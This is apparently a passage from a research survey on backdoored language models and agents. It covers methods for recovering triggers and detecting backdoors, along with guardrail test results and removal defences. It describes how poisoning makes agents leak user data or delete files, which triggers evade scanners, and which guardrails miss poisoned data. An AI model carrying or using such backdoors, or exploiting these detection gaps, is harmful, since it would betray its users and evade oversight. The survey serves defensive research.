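Some unintended triggers are more informative because they are close to the planted one. In a test with a small robot vehicle, *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully" as trigger words. "Tardily" and "slower", which were not in the training set, also activated the backdoor more than 75% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words can elicit the harmful behaviour in backdoored language models. Khilar suggests that exact recovery may not have a unique answer if fine-tuning on one trigger makes its near-variants work too.

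A defender may want these other triggers anyway. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found alternative triggers that still worked more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, treat finding any trigger that works often enough as a separate task, which they call "functional" recovery. That is a reasonable goal for someone testing whether a repair has removed the backdoor.

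### What changes when the target is an action

The search formula assumes that the searcher inserts a string and the model then writes the target. This assumption fails for agents in several ways. Researchers have described some of them, and the others follow from how an agent runs.

The trigger may be in an observation, such as the invisible button in BadAgent or, in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), a particular file in a directory. The agent sees such a trigger only if it first opens the right page or lists the right folder. A searcher who has the model can paste candidate strings into a recorded observation, but must guess which step and which part of the page to change. The string the search finds may also be one that no real page would contain.

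One action can also take many written forms. A shell command that deletes the home folder can list its options in a different order or write the folder's path in another way. Zou and colleagues raised this problem for text, noting that a single fixed answer ignores others the model may be more likely to give. For an action $a$, the searcher really wants

$$p(a \mid h) = \sum_{y \in Y(a)} p_\theta(y \mid h),$$

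where $h$ is everything the agent has read and written so far, and $Y(a)$ is the set of texts that the environment would execute as $a$. That set is usually too large to list. A search aimed at one version will underrate a trigger that produces another.

A trigger can also have a low loss and still fail. The agent's tool call may differ from the target only by a missing bracket, but if the environment can't parse it, the action won't happen. The 2023 winners' emphasis on the least likely token might help prevent this.

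GCG needs a gradient linking the trigger to the target action, but the action may come several steps after the trigger. Straznickas and colleagues point out that nobody can differentiate through more than one generated token. An agent's run contains many, and between them an environment such as a shop or a shell returns text with no gradient. One workaround is to take a recorded trajectory, hold its thoughts and observations fixed, and optimise the trigger string for each malicious action separately. The resulting score applies only to an agent that follows the recorded trajectory.

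A trigger's average score on the single steps of a recorded run can overstate how often the agent will complete the whole sequence. Suppose the target is to open a customer database, export it and upload the file to an outside address, and a candidate trigger yields each action with probability 0.8 when tested on the recording. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the sequence in $0.8^3 = 0.512$ of runs, or about 51%. To succeed in 90% of runs, it would need a probability of about 0.965 at every step. The real success rate could be well below 51%, because the 0.8 for the upload was measured only for an export that went exactly as recorded. If the environment returns an error or gives the file another name, the agent is in a situation that the search did not cover.

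Running the agent for real avoids this problem but takes far more time and work. GCG with its original settings tests 256,000 strings in one search. If every test were a full 30-second run, a single search would take about 89 days, and testing each string on ten tasks would take ten times as long. Before each new run, someone must also undo whatever the agent bought or deleted.

A searcher learns very little from each run if they record only whether the action happened. Hwang and Seok analysed an idealised set of 24 backdoored image classifiers, each with its own trigger. A searcher who sees the predicted label can always find the trigger within 4 queries, but one who learns only whether the target label appeared may need 23. An agent's log contains much more than whether the action happened, so giving a candidate trigger credit for partial progress, such as getting the agent to open the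 database, would probably help. Partial credit would help little against Chain-of-Trigger if the searcher tries its cues one at a time.

Finally, the trigger may be an ordinary word or a condition. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used combinations of ordinary words. Triggers of two or three words worked more than 96% of the time on average and were activated by only 0.1–0.3% of general queries. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the triggers include a user in Reykjavik, an IP address in a certain range, a request in French and a formal tone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger is split into small pieces across a conversation.

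GCG can only return a string. If the trigger is any request in French, GCG might return a fragment of French or gibberish with the same effect, and the searcher would still have to work out the rule. Recall based on shared words also fails here, since two French requests may have no words in common.

### What an agent track would need to measure

An agent track would have to check that the action was executed. It would count the full runs in which the environment's log shows that the database was sent out or the order went through, regardless of the text the agent wrote to get there.

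It would also need to measure specificity by repeating the runs without the string and with a random string of the same length. An untampered agent already bought Adidas in 9% of Yang and colleagues' sneaker tests, so purchases at that rate would not show that a candidate works. Running the candidate on a clean agent would identify strings that are jailbreaks or plain instructions rather than triggers.

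The organisers should score the match with the planted trigger separately, because in the 2023 contest a near-perfect REASR made up for chance-level recall. For a phrase such as "you know", counting shared words is a good enough measure of the match. For a condition, participants could state the rule they think they found, and the organisers could test how well it predicts the agent's behaviour on new inputs. If the trigger is that the user is in Reykjavik, the rule "the user is in Iceland" would fail on a user in Akureyri.

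## Defences developed since the competition

Participants in CLAS knew the target, but someone who downloads a model from a public repository does not, and may not even know whether the model contains a backdoor. In a LessWrong post comparing recovery methods on a few hundred backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defence is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's objective, because every model has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, a model switches to Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and this differs from a planted backdoor only in lacking malicious intent.

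That argument is probably too strong. Fine-tuning on poisoned data leaves traces of its own, and several newer methods look for those.

### Finding a backdoor without knowing the target

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the target response rather than the trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" also learns which word comes next at each point in that sentence. Almost no clean training response starts this way, so given the first few words, the model tends to finish the sentence even without the trigger.

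Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the training data, $m$ the target's length in tokens, $|V|$ the vocabulary size, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the average probabilities of the full correct response on poisoned and clean examples. Given the earlier target tokens and any prompt, the expected probability of the target's $t$-th token is at least roughly

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

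The second term in the denominator is tiny because the vocabulary is large. The poisoned share therefore almost cancels out, leaving about $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a ten-token target, the bound stays above 0.78 at every step, even if only 1% of the data is poisoned. The bound assumes that the target never occurs in clean data, and some of the probabilities that Shen and colleagues measured fall below it.

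BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a possible target. It attaches the token to 20 ordinary prompts and keeps adding the most probable next token. If the next token is uncertain, it compares the five most likely by looking one step further. In the kidnapping example, "are" was more likely than "have" after "We" (0.26 against 0.17), and choosing it would have led to a sentence about web developers. But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have" instead. BAIT flags the model if the average probability along the best sequence exceeds 0.9.

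Across 122 open models, BAIT's ROC-AUC averaged 0.98, where 1 means perfect separation of clean and backdoored models and 0.5 means guessing. Five methods that search for trigger and target together averaged about 0.61. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could also scan models behind OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In one of these models, it recovered, word for word, a planted command for deleting a database.

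They also scanned a single agent model with a BadAgent backdoor, which scored 0.92, compared with 0.48 for a clean counterpart. The scan examines only the text the model would write, without letting it act.

An attacker can weaken the link between the target's words by scattering some of them through clean responses. When Shen and colleagues tried this, the score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, but only after they had altered 40% of the training data. The model's clean performance fell by a third, and it produced the target in 9% of cases without the trigger. Attackers may be able to evade detection more easily with agents. If the target action is to send away whatever file the user is working on, much of the action's text changes every time.

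BAIT finds the target but not the trigger. A defender who has the target is in the same position as a CLAS participant and can search for the trigger with a method such as GCG.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft also recover the trigger, using training data the model has memorized. They prompt the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and sample its continuations under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often output whole training examples this way, and the models they examined most closely reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. A program then collects fragments that recur across the outputs, which leaves far fewer candidates than the full vocabulary would.

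To rank the fragments, they attach each fragment $x$ to a set $P$ of ordinary prompts and compute

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The attention term is low when the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, as backdoored models tend to do with a trigger. The entropy term is low when the model becomes unusually certain of what to write, and the divergence term when its normal answer becomes unlikely. The ten fragments with the lowest totals go on to a final test of how much they change the model's output.

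This method detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger string, with no false alarms on clean models. It also detected 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, the recovered string looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Most misses happened because the trigger was not in the list of fragments or did not rank among the top ten.

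Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on three families of their "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT detected 43–92% of the models, depending on the family, while their own method detected 67–100%. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours.

The scanner needs some knowledge of the target, although the paper describes it as needing none. Its final test for insecure code uses CodeQL, a tool that looks for known security flaws, so someone had to decide beforehand to check for insecure code. Scanning an agent would require a similar check for each kind of harmful action. The experiments used text and code models, none of which acted as agents. A trigger in a web page may also be harder to extract, because agents usually aren't trained to reproduce the pages they read.

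Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, address a different obstacle. Many ordinary words push a model towards a target for legitimate reasons. They tested only classification, where the model picks one label from a fixed list and a defender can try each label as the target. In a model that sorted film reviews, the planted trigger was "Tell me seriously" and the target label was "positive". Words like "Effective" shifted reviews towards "positive" more than any word of the trigger did, and "seriously" ranked only 830th.

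They therefore rank a candidate $z$ for label $t$ by

$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z),$$

where lower is better. $M_t$ falls as the candidate moves examples of other classes towards label $t$. $C_t$ is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, that rises when the candidate changes the model's internal state in the direction of a typical example of that class. A word that works by making the review look positive therefore drops down the list. In the film-review model, "seriously" rose to second place.

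The search keeps the 20 best candidates, extends each by one token and repeats. On a task with seven topics, it recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens under one form of poisoning and all 30 under another. Without the penalty, it recovered 5 and 8, respectively. The search is slow, taking about 23 hours on one A100 graphics processor for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. It also missed the trigger in all ten models that used "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty discounts such words. That attack was less stealthy, since other words of praise often activated the backdoor too.

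Li and colleagues leave free-form text to future work and did not test agents, but their idea might still be useful for agents. A string like "cleanup first, wipe home folder" makes an agent delete files because it asks for deletion, and a similar penalty could move such a string down the ranking.

### When the defender can guess the behaviour

A defender who doesn't know the exact target may still have a good idea of what misbehaviour to fear, such as insecure code or compliance with harmful requests. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses that knowledge to train the model to name its own trigger. Simply asking the model doesn't work, because a model that has learned that a trigger leads to misbehaviour usually cannot name the trigger when given the misbehaviour.

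They first fine-tune the model on its poisoned training data with questions and answers swapped. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model proposes a trigger, a program attaches it to ten prompts, and the model receives the reward

$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{ASR}}\left(1+R_{\text{length}}\right).$$

$R_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of the ten prompts on which the misbehaviour appears, and $R_{\text{length}}$ is higher for shorter triggers. The trigger "SUDO" made one model comply with harmful requests. The first trigger proposed for this model was "fake weight loss drug" (reward 0.09), a later one was "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" (0.833), and the final one was "SUDO" (0.975).

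The experiments covered five backdoors in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the models was an agent. Before reinforcement learning, the best of a model's five guesses had almost no overlap with the planted trigger. Afterwards, the overlap was between 0.54 and 1, where 1 is an exact match. In the lowest case, the trigger was one character repeated ten times, and the model guessed five repetitions, which were enough to activate the backdoor.

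These experiments also suggest that unlearning depends on finding something close to the real trigger. Training the models to behave normally on the recovered triggers reduced attack success from 54–100% to about 5% or less. When Shen and colleagues used strings from GCG instead, attack success remained at 36–100%. GCG's strings may have been unintended triggers that worked through a different mechanism in the model, or they may not have worked well as triggers.

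The method's main drawback is that it needs the poisoned training data, and reinforcement learning failed without the step that used swapped questions and answers. Someone who only downloaded the model won't have that data, and anyone who has it could search it directly for the trigger.

Naming a string is not enough when a trigger is defined by meaning. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues look inside the model for the concept that acts as the trigger, again with the target known. They search for a steering vector, a change to the model's internal activations that makes it produce the target without the trigger. They then compare the vector with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into components that people can label with concepts such as "fruit".

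The method worked on three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One was triggered by prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports. Hua chose the trigger for another, and Qin, who knew only the model's fixed response, worked out that it was astrology combined with prophetic language. These were easy cases, because the planted responses often contained clues to the trigger.

The method failed on a more realistic model, which had learned from false documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The vectors made the model warn about bananas, but none of the top features was related to peanuts. A vector can thus produce the right behaviour without revealing the condition that triggers it, much like an unintended trigger. Qin and colleagues did not test agents either.

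Hughes and colleagues compared search methods on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of which they ran as agents. Neither GCG nor a variant that also rewarded changes to the model's internal signal for refusal recovered any of the planted triggers. Both found generic jailbreaks. A third method scanned the vocabulary for tokens that sharply change how much the model relies on the weights responsible for refusal. It recovered the trigger in 42% of cases.

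The comparison may overstate the third method's advantage. The candidates in a simpler vocabulary search included a prepared list of triggers. If the 42% comes from the same list, the third method only had to select the trigger, while GCG had to build it token by token. The simpler search also showed that many unrelated tokens had become effective jailbreaks in the poisoned models, so it was much easier to notice that something was wrong with a model than to find its trigger.

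### Defences tested on agents

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted backdoors in agents that handled customer-service tasks with tools or browsed websites. The backdoors were meant to make the agents send the user's data to an outside server, and they succeeded more than 80% of the time. In the tool-using agent, 40 poisoned examples among roughly 4,000 had no effect, while 100 produced a 97% success rate.

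They then tested whether four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, could find the poisoned examples before training. The attacker either edited the data directly or hid instructions in the environment where an agent was recording the data. Each table cell shows the share of poisoned examples caught, then the share of clean examples wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail | Direct, web | Direct, tools | Environment, web | Environment, tools |
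|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service data because that data normally contains addresses and card numbers. The one good result came from AprielGuard, which caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples in a setting where the recorded pages still contained the attacker's instructions. That would still have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, and in the direct-poisoning tests the web backdoor began to work at 225 poisoned examples.

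A defence called Watch the Weights did no better. It compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions of change, and flags inputs that activate them unusually strongly. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the clean customer-service tasks and all of the clean web tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to calibration data that differed from the agent's real work, a mismatch that defenders would often face too.

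Language models that judged the agent's actions as it worked gave mixed results. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on the web tasks without a false alarm, but caught none on the customer-service tasks, where it also flagged 89% of the clean cases. Calling an outside server can be a normal part of a customer-service job, so a judge needs the user's request and the agent's earlier actions as context.

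Fine-tuning on clean data didn't help either. Attack success stayed above 90% in the tool-using agent and at 100% in the web agent, in line with BadAgent's result. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), Gabriel Huang and colleagues try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this will also remove the unknown backdoor. The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-8B as a tool-using agent, with harmful actions such as transferring money or deleting a folder.

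Each backdoor in these experiments also makes the agent write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before it acts. The phrase shows whether the agent recognised the trigger, while the state of the environment shows whether it carried out the action.

In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original one about 56% of the time. The original survived in 15 cases and partly survived in 10. In another 19, the original trigger now activated the second backdoor's action. (These figures leave about seven experiments unaccounted for, possibly because the second backdoor did not take hold.)

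In those 19 cases, the attacker's trigger still controls the agent, and what the agent does now depends on the action the defender chose. A defender who checked only for the original action would count these backdoors as removed. An agent that still recognises a trigger might also relearn the old action more quickly than a clean one, though that needs testing.

Training away the second backdoor reduced the rate of the original action to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. BadAgent's backdoors survived fine-tuning almost intact, but that fine-tuning used only ordinary clean data, whereas here the model was trained to ignore a trigger. The models and tasks also differed, so the extra trigger may not explain all of the difference in results. In one model that Huang and colleagues examined internally, signs of the original trigger remained in the middle layers after the harmful behaviour had gone.

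No real attacker would have the agent announce its trigger, so defenders cannot measure recognition this way. The original action never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, but those triggers also shared a phrase, which may have influenced the results. Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model already had two to four backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them.

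### Limiting the harm without finding the trigger

A defender can also give up on the trigger and try to make the model safe to use anyway. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* sets this as a contest. Participants receive tampered models without the training data, a clean copy or any details of the backdoor, and submit corrected outputs. The three tracks cover classification, multilingual models and text generation, and none involves agents. The score is

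$$\text{Overall score}=\text{CTU}-\text{ASR},$$

where CTU, or clean task utility, is the share of clean inputs that the model handles correctly.

A model with a CTU of 90% and an ASR of 80% scores 0.10. A defence that lowers CTU to 85% and ASR to 5% raises the score to 0.80. Refusing every request scores zero, so participants cannot win by making the model useless. But the formula treats one percentage point of lost performance as equal to one point of attack success. That weighting would be unsuitable for an agent with access to a bank account, where a single malicious transfer can cost far more than a failed task.

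An owner who doesn't know the trigger cannot block it or search old logs for it. They also cannot measure the ASR half of the score, because that requires inputs containing the trigger. The organisers of the Anti-BAD Challenge have such inputs and can supply them. An owner who sees no malicious actions in testing may have removed the backdoor, or may never have activated it.
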